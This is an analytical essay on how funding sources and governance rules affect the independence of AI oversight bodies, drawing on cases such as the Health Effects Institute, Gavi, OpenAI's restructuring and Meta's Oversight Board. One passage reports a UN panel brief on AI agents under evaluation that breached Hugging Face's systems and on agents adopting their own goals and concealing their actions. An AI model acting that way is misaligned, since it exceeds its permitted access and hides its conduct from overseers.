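Even the funders can end up worse off than they need to be. In Bernheim and Whinston's example, two bidders compete for an object in two parts. One values the first part at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. The other values them at 5, 6 and 7. The total value is highest, at 12, when each gets the part it values more. But if both bid only for the whole, each offers 7, the first bidder takes everything, and the total is 8. Neither can do better by bidding for a part while the other bids only for the whole. Similarly, funders might each give an institute general support, with none paying specifically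 for the awkward assessment because no other funder does.

The assumption I would least expect to hold for an institute is that the bidders know one another's values.

The company probably knows about the paragraph on its chief executive, because the institute will have asked it to check the facts. The foundation learns of the paragraph only on publication, or not at all if the director cuts it. The foundation therefore offers nothing to keep it in, and the company can get it cut for little. One remedy would be to send draft findings to every funder at the same time, or to none.

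*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) examines splitting the job of monitoring a firm among several self-interested regulators. Each then has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The result holds only if each regulator proposes only deals the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. Still, it adds to the case for a second institute with separate donors, which may be more useful than adding a third donor to the first.

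### Three funders and an unwelcome finding

A hypothetical example illustrates how mixed funding can affect an institute's risk of losing its funding. If each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing after an unwelcome finding, an institute with only one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its funding.

If an institution has three funders who contribute equally and decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance that all three stay is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The chance of losing at least one is therefore 48.8%. The chance that exactly two leave is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three leave is 0.8%, so the institution has a 10.4% chance of losing most of its budget.

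| Illustrative arrangement | Loses some or all of its budget | Loses most or all of it | Loses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three equal funders, all independent | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Three equal funders, two of whom always act together | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| Three equal funders who always act together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average loss is a fifth of the budget in every row. Having several independent funders makes losses smaller but more frequent, which is better for an institute with reserves. But a director who cannot bear to lose any funder might become more timid after the funding is diversified, because the chance of losing at least one has risen from 20% to almost half.

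If two of the three funders act together, the chance of losing most of the budget returns to 20%, so the institute is no better protected against that loss than it was with one funder. The same is true if a single funder provides 60% of the money, which is one reason to cap each funder's share.

The risk also grows with each unwelcome finding. Suppose the institute publishes ten of them over thirty years and replaces any funders it loses before publishing the next. Its chance of losing most of its budget at least once is 89% with a sole funder and still 67% with three independent ones. So even independent funders would not be enough to carry an institute through several decades without some other source of security.

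The calculation assumes that every finding offends every funder. If a finding offends just one, the institute risks only a third of its money. But more findings will probably offend at least one of three funders than would offend a single funder, as with the company and the foundation above.

### Donors with money in AI companies

This protection depends on the funders having separate interests, and in AI philanthropy they often don't. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as the lead investor. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Tallinn and Schmidt were later among the philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic also funded. The three count as separate funders even though Tallinn and Schmidt had invested in Anthropic.

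The three would not necessarily act together. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so he seems unlikely to punish an evaluator for criticising an AI company. A shareholder may want stricter safety rules than the company's managers do, for moral reasons or because a disaster would destroy the investment. The fund also has other donors. But the shareholding is a reason not to assume that the three are independent.

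Foundations can have the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI's business after the company's restructuring in October 2025, so how much it can give depends heavily on OpenAI's value. An institute funded by both the foundation and the company would come close to having a single funder. Most foundations are much less exposed. They hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet as part of broad portfolios, and one harsh report on a safety framework would hardly affect their returns.

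But these holdings could make funders leave together even if none of them were offended. If AI shares fell sharply, the companies would cut their spending, the investors would have less to give away, and the foundations' endowments would shrink, all in the same year. A donor who has already moved AI shares into a charity no longer profits from them personally, but the charity's budget still depends on their price. Governments are useful co-funders because, although a crash would reduce their tax revenue too, they have many other sources of income.

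The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, illustrates dependence on one such donor. It opened in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had ties to AI companies through his investment in Anthropic and his fortune from Facebook, now Meta, and Open Philanthropy had a tie to OpenAI, to which it had granted $30 million in 2017.

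In October 2023 three CSET researchers published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. They credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot to avoid speeding up the race between companies. One of the three, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her about the paper.

The paper favoured a company in which CSET's main donor had invested, and Toner had criticised a company that she helped to oversee and that the same donor had supported. Neither fact comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. CSET also had an advantage over the director in the running example, because under a five-year grant most findings come out when no renewal is due.

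### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has more varied funders, but it still faces an accusation of this kind. According to the UN, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation.

On 25 September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. He alleges that the panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That one quoted word could mean that the UN conceded a problem with the panel's work, or only that some members had interests to declare. No second outlet appears to have confirmed the story.

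Some connections between panel members and AI donors are public. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. When LawZero launched in 2025, its donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt's philanthropy. These donations link Bengio to people who invested in Anthropic, but they do not show that those people influenced the panel.

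Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) critique the panel's own funding in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They note that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel did not publish the amounts, any conditions attached, or declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture". Their article came out in July, before Ahmed's, and doesn't corroborate his allegation about donors to OpenAI and Anthropic.

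If those donors wanted leniency, they don't seem to have got it. Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel released a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel found "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. An investor trying to protect OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted such a brief.

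A donor who worries about catastrophic risk might have been pleased with it, though. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's first report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They say these priorities match the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranks its topics.

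If donors have influenced the panel, they are more likely to have moved it towards their view of the danger than to have made it lenient towards companies. But an independent panel could easily have chosen the same priorities, particularly after a real breach. Outsiders cannot tell donor influence from independent judgment without knowing how the panel made its choices.

The panel's rules offer little help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. In the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

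Other scientific bodies have workable models for handling members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues describe how the European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend the more open approach for the AI panel, and rules on when members must step aside. They also want governments to pool their contributions so that no piece of work is tied to one government's money.

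The critique discloses ties of its own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which also helps fund the panel. One article is weak evidence, but its publication suggests that a funder can tolerate criticism of work it supports.

### Work that nobody else would fund

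Donors with AI holdings have a good answer to some of these objections. People who took advanced AI seriously before most governments did were likely both to invest in it and to worry about it, so excluding anyone with a stake in an AI company would have excluded much of the private money for studying its risks. On this view, the realistic alternative to Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET was a smaller centre or none at all, and anyone who objects to the donor needs to identify who else would have paid.

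I find this convincing as a reason to accept such money at the start.

The claim that nobody else would pay is less convincing as a reason to keep depending on a large donor. Governments now pay for some of the same work, as the UK and Canada do through the Alignment Project, so the claim needs fresh evidence each time a grant comes up for renewal. A very large donor can also make the claim come true, because other funders may see that a field already has a rich donor and put their money elsewhere.

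A new institution could take the money for a fixed term of several years, publish the donor's holdings in AI companies, and use the time to find other support. When choosing the next funder, it should ask what would make both funders leave at once. If a fall in Anthropic's share price or one unflattering chapter would do so, the second funder adds money but very little protection.

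## What happened to earlier bodies with mixed funding

Five earlier ventures took money from people with a stake in their decisions. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution, Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Partnership on AI publishes guidance on responsible AI. American health officials ran a trial of moderate drinking largely on alcohol companies' money. OpenAI began as a charity and now builds some of the most capable AI models. None closely resembles Wallsten's institute, and OpenAI does not oversee anyone. But each had rules meant to keep funders away from decisions, and events later tested those rules.

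### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's science. In 1977, Congress told the agency to ban any vehicle part that threatened public health and required manufacturers to prove that theirs did not, so the manufacturers needed research that the EPA would believe. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) credits Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, with persuading the heads of the big car companies to share the cost of an independent institute with the agency. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) opened in 1980, with about $3 million a year from each side.

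The sponsors kept some influence. They tell HEI what research they need, and the EPA and the industry must both accept each board member. Wallsten would allow donors no such veto. The veto probably does less harm at HEI than it would with a single funder, because each side can block a candidate who leans towards the other. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, who was hard to dismiss as an industry man.

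HEI's rules give sponsors no further role. Greenbaum (2012), then HEI's president, told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that no current employee of a sponsor may sit on the board or the standing scientific committees. One committee selects studies through open competition and oversees them. A separate committee, which has had no part in the study, reviews the results and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with them. HEI publishes all findings, whether or not they show an effect, and takes no position on policy.

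Under rules like these, the director in the running example would struggle to quietly cut the paragraph about the chief executive, because the reviewers would have read the original and would be publishing their own comments on it.

HEI's biggest test began in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine-particle pollution, relying partly on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a 26% higher risk of death in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A study using American Cancer Society data had followed 552,138 adults and found a 17% higher risk in the same comparison. Industry and members of Congress questioned the methods, and some critics demanded the underlying data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep confidential.

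Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which ran a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited a sample of the original records, recalculated the results, and then tested whether they would disappear with other statistical methods and additional variables. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) gives the recalculated differences as 28% and 18%, almost the same as the originals.

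In further tests, the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and also when it accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible. This was somewhat inconvenient for an agency that had just singled out fine particles. HEI published these findings together with the main result.

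This is the best evidence in the five histories that a jointly funded body can publish a finding unwelcome to some of its funders. Twenty-eight makers and sellers of vehicles and engines were paying about half of HEI's budget and had an obvious interest in weaker limits. But the case is poor evidence that HEI could defy the EPA, which paid the other half and got broadly the answer it wanted.

Independence may have made HEI less useful. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, found that EPA and industry officials considered the research credible and objective. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current policy, a modest share for an institute that exists to inform such policy. According to Guston and colleagues, the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1993 that HEI's work was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness.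 The academy advised HEI to find sponsors outside the car industry and to worry less about keeping the two halves of its funding equal.

HEI did broaden its support, but it still relies heavily on the EPA, whose funding has become less secure. Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reported a five-year grant of $25 million. The EPA awarded the same amount for 2015–2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and again for the five years to March 2025, according to its *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The next grant is for $15 million and runs from September 2025 to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending records. It is 40% smaller than the previous grant and follows a five-month gap. It averages $3 million a year, which is what the EPA paid when HEI began and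 a dollar bought about four times as much.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and at the latest rate they would run out in late 2027. Total income rose slightly, to $13.3 million, and industry contributions held steady at about $5.3 million. But EPA grants for the core health programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while EPA contracts for research on energy, mainly oil and gas, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million.

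None of this shows that the EPA was punishing HEI for its findings, since the agency may just have wanted to spend less. But HEI's rules govern what sponsors can do to a study, and don't stop them from funding fewer or different studies.

They also cannot make a sponsor use the results. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the EPA would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it set air pollution limits. HEI can still measure how many people air pollution kills, but its main government sponsor has decided to give such findings less weight, which it could do without changing any of HEI's research.

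### The trial of moderate drinking

A trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a similar mix of public and industry money, and it ended within months. The researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or over to have one alcoholic drink a day or none, and to count new cases of heart disease and diabetes. BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018) reports commitments of $20 million from the NIH's alcohol institute and $67.7 million from outside. Healio (2018) lists the corporate donors as Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard.

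The companies funded the researchers indirectly, through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that Congress created to bring private money into public research. The NIH was supposed to choose the scientists through its normal competition. In principle, this kept the donors out of both the trial's design and the choice of who would run it.

NIH officials and the alcohol industry had been in touch long before the foundation was involved. An official review found "early and frequent engagement" between them from 2013, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). MDedge adds that senior staff exchanged frequent emails with companies and selected outside scientists, including the trial's eventual leader, before the NIH invited anyone to apply. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following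 ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) reports that several officials also hid important facts from their colleagues and from the foundation, which could hardly block contacts it did not know about.

The reviewers concluded that these contacts appeared to "intentionally bias the framing of the scientific premise" towards a benefit from moderate drinking, as quoted in *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*. They also doubted whether the trial would adequately address other consequences of drinking, such as cancer. If a trial is good at detecting the benefit its sponsor hopes for and bad at detecting the harm its sponsor fears, it will give a flattering result even when every number is accurate and the analysis is honest. An AI company could get the same effect by helping to choose which dangerous capabilities an evaluator tests for.

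Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* reports that officials and outside researchers had also biased the grant review towards particular scientists, and that an advisory council voted unanimously to end the trial. The NIH ended it on 15 June 2018. By then the trial had enrolled 108 people, according to Gizmodo's *NIH Pulls the Plug on Controversial Drinking Study*. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, doubted that its results could be credible enough to influence decisions. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that George Koob, who ran the alcohol institute, called the trial "irrevocably damaged".

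This case fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture awkwardly, because public officials sought the industry's money. The Hospitalist reports that a preliminary second inquiry found that a small number of employees had broken NIH policy by soliciting gifts. The trial also never produced a result, so nobody can say how inaccurate it would have been.

Having several donors did not protect the trial's independence. The five drinks companies were rivals, but all of them would benefit if doctors believed that a daily drink was good for the heart. The government's contribution did little to protect it either, because the officials responsible wanted the trial to go ahead and needed the companies to pay.

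Outside scrutiny did help. The New York Times obtained emails and travel records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the findings it published in March 2018 prompted the review. That law would not cover a private institute like Wallsten's, which would need its own rule, such as a public log of every contact with a possible donor, including those made before the donor has offered anything.

### Gavi

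Gavi takes almost the opposite approach to HEI and gives interested parties seats on its board. It began in 2000 with a five-year pledge of $750 million from the Gates Foundation, and governments now provide most of its money. Of the 28 board seats, donor governments hold five and the governments of countries that receive vaccines hold another five. The Gates Foundation, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank have one each, as do civil society and research institutes. Vaccine makers have two, one for companies in rich countries and one for companies in developing countries. Nine members represent no organization or group, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat but has no vote. Members are supposed to withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

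The vaccine makers' seats on Gavi's board have attracted the most criticism, because Gavi spends much of its money on their products. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam have called the arrangement a conflict of interest. They also objected to the price of the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. Under a 2009 scheme, donors set aside $1.5 billion to top up the price for companies that agreed to supply the vaccine to poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received about $7 a dose at first and up to $3.50 after that. Critics thought this was too generous for vaccines that both companies had already developed for rich countries.

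The scheme's defenders reply that companies would not have built enough factories without it. In a 2020 paper, Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the programme had helped immunise 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. Kremer isn't neutral, because he helped to design this type of scheme. The price dropped to $2 a dose when the Serum Institute of India began to compete with the two suppliers around 2020, which suggests that the shortage of suppliers affected the price more than the two board seats did. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues, which would buy from an industry with very few companies.

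In a 2014 article, the anthropologist Katerini Storeng argued that the Gates Foundation's preference for measurable, technical solutions had pushed Gavi towards new vaccines and away from the clinics and staff needed to deliver them. Her evidence came largely from interviews, so it cannot show how Gavi would have spent the money otherwise. But a founding donor with a permanent board seat could plausibly shape priorities without winning a formal vote.

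Gavi also lost a major government donor. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a fundraising summit in Brussels that the United States would give nothing more until Gavi took vaccine safety seriously. The previous administration had pledged about $1.6 billion over five years. Gavi had hoped to raise $11.9 billion for 2026–2030, but the summit secured a little over $9 billion. In July the board approved a budget of about $10 billion, 16% less than planned.

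A cut of that size means fewer vaccinations, and Gavi had warned that losing American support could cause more than a million deaths. Gavi survived as an institution, though. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had set a new condition for releasing more money, which was that Gavi phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that the World Health Organization considers safe. Gavi already had a budget that did not depend on that money, whereas a body funded entirely by Washington would have had to obey or close.

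### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI also seats companies beside their critics, but it has less to decide. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it and supplied the early money, and Apple joined a few months later. The equal split of board seats is the main limit on the funders' influence over the Partnership's decisions.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. Its leaders wrote that they had seen no sign of the Partnership changing its corporate members' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society systematically. They added that the Partnership's approach was hard to reconcile with Access Now's support for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

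Two of the Partnership's publications illustrate the problem. In 2019 it published a report saying that courts should not rely on software that predicts reoffending to decide who stays in jail before trial. The big technology companies did not sell the main products in that market. In 2020 it published a guide to facial recognition, which some of its founders did sell. The guide explained how the technology works but did not recommend whether anyone should use it. This difference is what one would expect from a body that needs its members' agreement, though two documents do not establish a pattern, and the Partnership may have thought that a neutral explanation was more useful. Wallsten claims more generally that industry-funded bodies "gravitate toward consensus".

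The Partnership now combines contributions from companies with grants from foundations. This makes losing one company's money easier to withstand, but the Partnership still needs companies to take part. Its guidance on AI-generated media, for example, attracted OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC in 2023, and would have mattered much less without them. A company can therefore pressure the Partnership by threatening to leave, even if a foundation offers to replace its full contribution.

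### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others said they had committed $1 billion, so that it could work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The non-profit eventually received about $130 million in donations.

In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Few technology companies have adopted stricter rules than this one did. The non-profit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and investors had to accept that the mission came before their profits.

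On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

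Investors had no vote in these events. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company running afterwards, because the company could lose both its staff and its computing power to Microsoft. The staff may also have had good reasons to object, since the directors barely explained their decision, and a law firm that later reviewed it concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

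Investors then began to ask for changes to OpenAI's structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the non-profit would give up control. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

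The final version of OpenAI's restructuring, which took effect in October 2025, removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the shares. The foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. But the two boards had almost the same members at the time, so the foundation's board would have to overrule decisions its own members had helped make.

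OpenAI defended the change by arguing that its mission required far more capital than anyone had foreseen, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that the foundation, with shares then worth about $130 billion, was one of the richest charities in the world. The argument about capital is hard to dismiss, because a laboratory funded only by $130 million of donations would have fallen far behind its rivals and had little influence over how they built AI.

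The argument has no natural stopping point, because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising and there will always be another concession that brings in more capital. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to Wallsten, in February 2026 its rival Anthropic dropped a promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, and cited competition as a reason. Anthropic has a different legal structure, which suggests that competition puts pressure on almost any structure.

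An oversight body doesn't have to join that race. Wallsten's institute would cost about $12 million a year, so it could lose a donor who gave as much as an investor would and still find the money elsewhere.

### Several funders or strict rules

| Body | Main funders | Barrier between funders and decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | Independent board, no current sponsor staff, separate published review | Upheld research that hurt one sponsor; the other later cut its core grant |
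| Drinking trial | NIH and five alcohol companies | An intermediary foundation, which officials bypassed | NIH stopped it after 108 people had enrolled |
| Gavi | Governments and the Gates Foundation | Interested parties on the board, with rules on withdrawing | Survived the loss of a major donor with a smaller budget |
| Partnership on AI | Technology companies, later foundations too | Equal board seats for companies and non-profits | Useful guidance; a critic left because members had not changed |
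| OpenAI | Donors, then investors | A non-profit board with legal control | Investors gained uncapped returns; the non-profit kept formal control |

The number of funders explains little about whether these bodies made independent decisions. The drinking trial had at least six and failed badly. Several large companies funded the Partnership from the start, and it still avoided confronting them. HEI effectively had two funders, the EPA and the vehicle industry, and has the best record of the five. Unlike the other bodies' funders, HEI's wanted different answers, so a car maker could not ask for a softer report without giving the EPA a reason to object.

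The rules explain more. HEI's rules kept sponsors out of the whole process, from choosing studies to publishing the review, whereas the drinking trial's rules put a barrier only around the payments. But OpenAI is a serious counterexample, because its board had more formal power than HEI's and lost the first big fight in which it used that power. The difference seems to be that HEI could enforce its rules and survive a sponsor's anger for a while, whereas OpenAI could not survive the departure of its staff.

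The number of funders matters more for survival. Gavi could absorb the United States' departure by shrinking by a sixth, while HEI, which has only two main sponsors, has trouble replacing half of one sponsor's core grant. A new AI institution would therefore need both strict rules to protect its findings and several independent funders to keep it running.

HEI may have succeeded because of the 1977 law rather than its own design, since the law gave manufacturers a reason to pay for research they could not control. AI companies would have a similar reason if they had to prove to a regulator that their models were safe. Without such a law, a company that dislikes an AI institute's findings can stop paying, and HEI's rules might not work nearly as well.

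Five cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Suppose each body either succeeded or failed, and an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each. The chance that this feature matches all five outcomes is 1 in 32. But a researcher can compare institutions on many features, such as size, age, country or the chairman's background. With twenty independent features like this, the chance that at least one matches all five outcomes is about 47%.

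The selection is also biased toward bodies that are well known because something notable happened to them. A jointly funded institute that quietly softened its reports for thirty years would probably have been missed. The conclusions could also have changed if the selection had included Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded through a trust; FINRA and the nuclear operators' institute, which are funded by the firms they oversee; or the Global Partnership on AI, which governments merged into the OECD's work in 2024.

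There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether funders influence results. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers on the sponsorship of drug and device studies. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product about 27% more often than other studies, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. That is a good reason to expect funding to matter, but the review did not compare the rules that bound sponsors. Such a comparison would need dozens of jointly funded bodies, including those that closed unnoticed.

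## Endowments, trusts, levies and limits on donors

The Health Effects Institute's rules kept its sponsors away from its findings, but they could not stop the EPA from cutting its funding. Four financial devices address that threat by taking some power away from funders, though each leaves them some. An endowment replaces yearly grants with investment income, an irrevocable trust stops a donor from taking money back, a levy makes payment compulsory, and a cap limits how much of the budget one source can supply.

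### What $250 million buys

If trustees spend 5% of a $250 million endowment each year, they have $12.5 million, enough to cover the $11.62 million that Wallsten's institute would cost. The company in the running example could no longer use the spring grant to pressure the director, because the institute would not need it.

If the investments return 5% and the trustees spend 5%, the capital stays at $250 million and the income at $12.5 million, while salaries and rent go up. With inflation at 3%, costs exceed income within three years. After thirty years the institute would need $28.2 million a year to do the same work, and the endowment would cover 44% of it. To keep up, the investments have to earn 8%, which covers the 5% draw plus inflation.

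| Yearly return, with a 5% draw and 3% inflation | Income at the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.5m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| 7% | $12.5m | $15.2m | $22.6m |
| 8% | $12.5m | $16.8m | $30.3m |
| Cost of Wallsten's institute | $11.6m | $15.6m | $28.2m |

The trustees could instead ignore the 5% rule and spend whatever the budget requires. With a 5% return, the money would run out in the thirtieth year. They could also start with more capital and spend a smaller share of it each year. If they expect to earn 7%, they can spend 4% and let the rest offset inflation, but they would need about $290 million. If they expect 6%, they can spend only 3% and would need about $387 million. These figures may still be too low, because an institute that competes with AI companies for staff will probably have to raise salaries faster than prices rise.

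Falling markets can also reduce the endowment's income. A 30% drop in its value would cut the 5% draw to $8.75 million, almost $3 million less than the budget. Many endowments spend a percentage of their average value over several years, but this only spreads the loss out. A director who is $3 million short has to ask for more money, and the companies that paid for the endowment are the obvious source.

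### The Santa Fe Institute

Wallsten's structural model is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico that Los Alamos scientists founded in 1984 to study complex systems. Wallsten reports that its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, but that forty years later it runs on $9–11 million a year with recurring deficits.

That understates what the institute costs. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show revenue of $11.4 million in 2022 and $9.2 million in 2023. The institute spent $15.4 million and $16.7 million in those years, and $17.0 million in 2024. If Wallsten's institute, which he models on Santa Fe, cost as much as Santa Fe did in 2024, a 5% draw on $250 million would cover less than three quarters of its spending. Even the $300 million that Santa Fe's founders wanted would yield only $15 million at that rate.

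The deficits, however, are less alarming than they sound. Santa Fe ran a deficit in five of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, but it received $54 million in contributions in 2021 and $47 million in 2024. American charities generally record a multi-year gift in the year the donor promises it, so a deficit the following year can simply mean that the charity is spending the gift.

Still, those two years brought in 46% of Santa Fe's revenue for the whole period. Santa Fe can tolerate such swings partly because nobody expects it to publish judgments of its donors. An AI institute that depended on an enormous gift every few years would be cautious about criticizing anyone who might make the next one.

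The Santa Fe Institute had net assets of $84.4 million at the end of 2024. If it could invest all of that, drawing 5% a year would pay for about a quarter of its spending. So a research institute can survive for forty years without a full endowment, but Santa Fe's founders did not find one easy to raise. Wallsten fairly replies that the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily afford $250 million, so the obstacle for them is willingness to give.

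His fallback plan includes a $50 million endowment, which would yield $2.5 million a year and leave about $9.1 million to raise from other sources. He wants the large endowment because continuing company money "creates perpetual leverage", but he also calls a mix of funding streams the most resilient model.

He is right both times because he is describing different dangers. An endowment protects the institute from an angry donor, while several sources of funding protect it from a bad decade in the markets.

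The founders could get some of both by deciding which work the endowment pays for. At a cautious 4% draw, $50 million yields $2 million a year, enough for about four people at Wallsten's average cost per employee. Those four could write the yearly assessment of safety frameworks, while annual grants paid for workshops and visiting scholars. A company angry about the assessment could still cancel its contribution to the workshops, and the director would then have to answer to the colleagues who lost their funding. The arrangement would work better if the companies under assessment gave only to the endowment.

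### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to put a company's money beyond the company's reach. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust to pay for a panel of outside experts who would review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It contributed $130 million and committed another $150 million in 2022. The board says that the contributions are irrevocable and that the trust can use them only to fund, manage and oversee the board.

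The board was free to criticise Meta because the company could not take back the money it had put into the trust. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would drop its third-party fact-checkers. Three months later, according to TheWrap, the board said that Meta had "announced hastily" a change that departed from its regular procedure, and had published nothing about any review of the human rights consequences. Meta put more money into the trust the following year.

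In the same episode, the trust did not stop Meta from making one of its largest policy changes in years without giving the board much of a role. According to the Oversight Board (2026), its decisions on individual pieces of content bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that even the content decisions "technically bind no one", since the board has no legal authority and depends on Meta's promise to comply.

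Meta has often taken the advice anyway. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the board made between 2020 and 2025. That is a good record for an advisory body, but the figure may include partial changes, and a board that wants results has a reason to recommend things the company will accept.

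The trust's main weakness is that it was never large enough to work as an endowment. A 5% draw on $280 million would produce $14 million a year. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). A body that costs this much uses up its capital and has to ask its donor for more.

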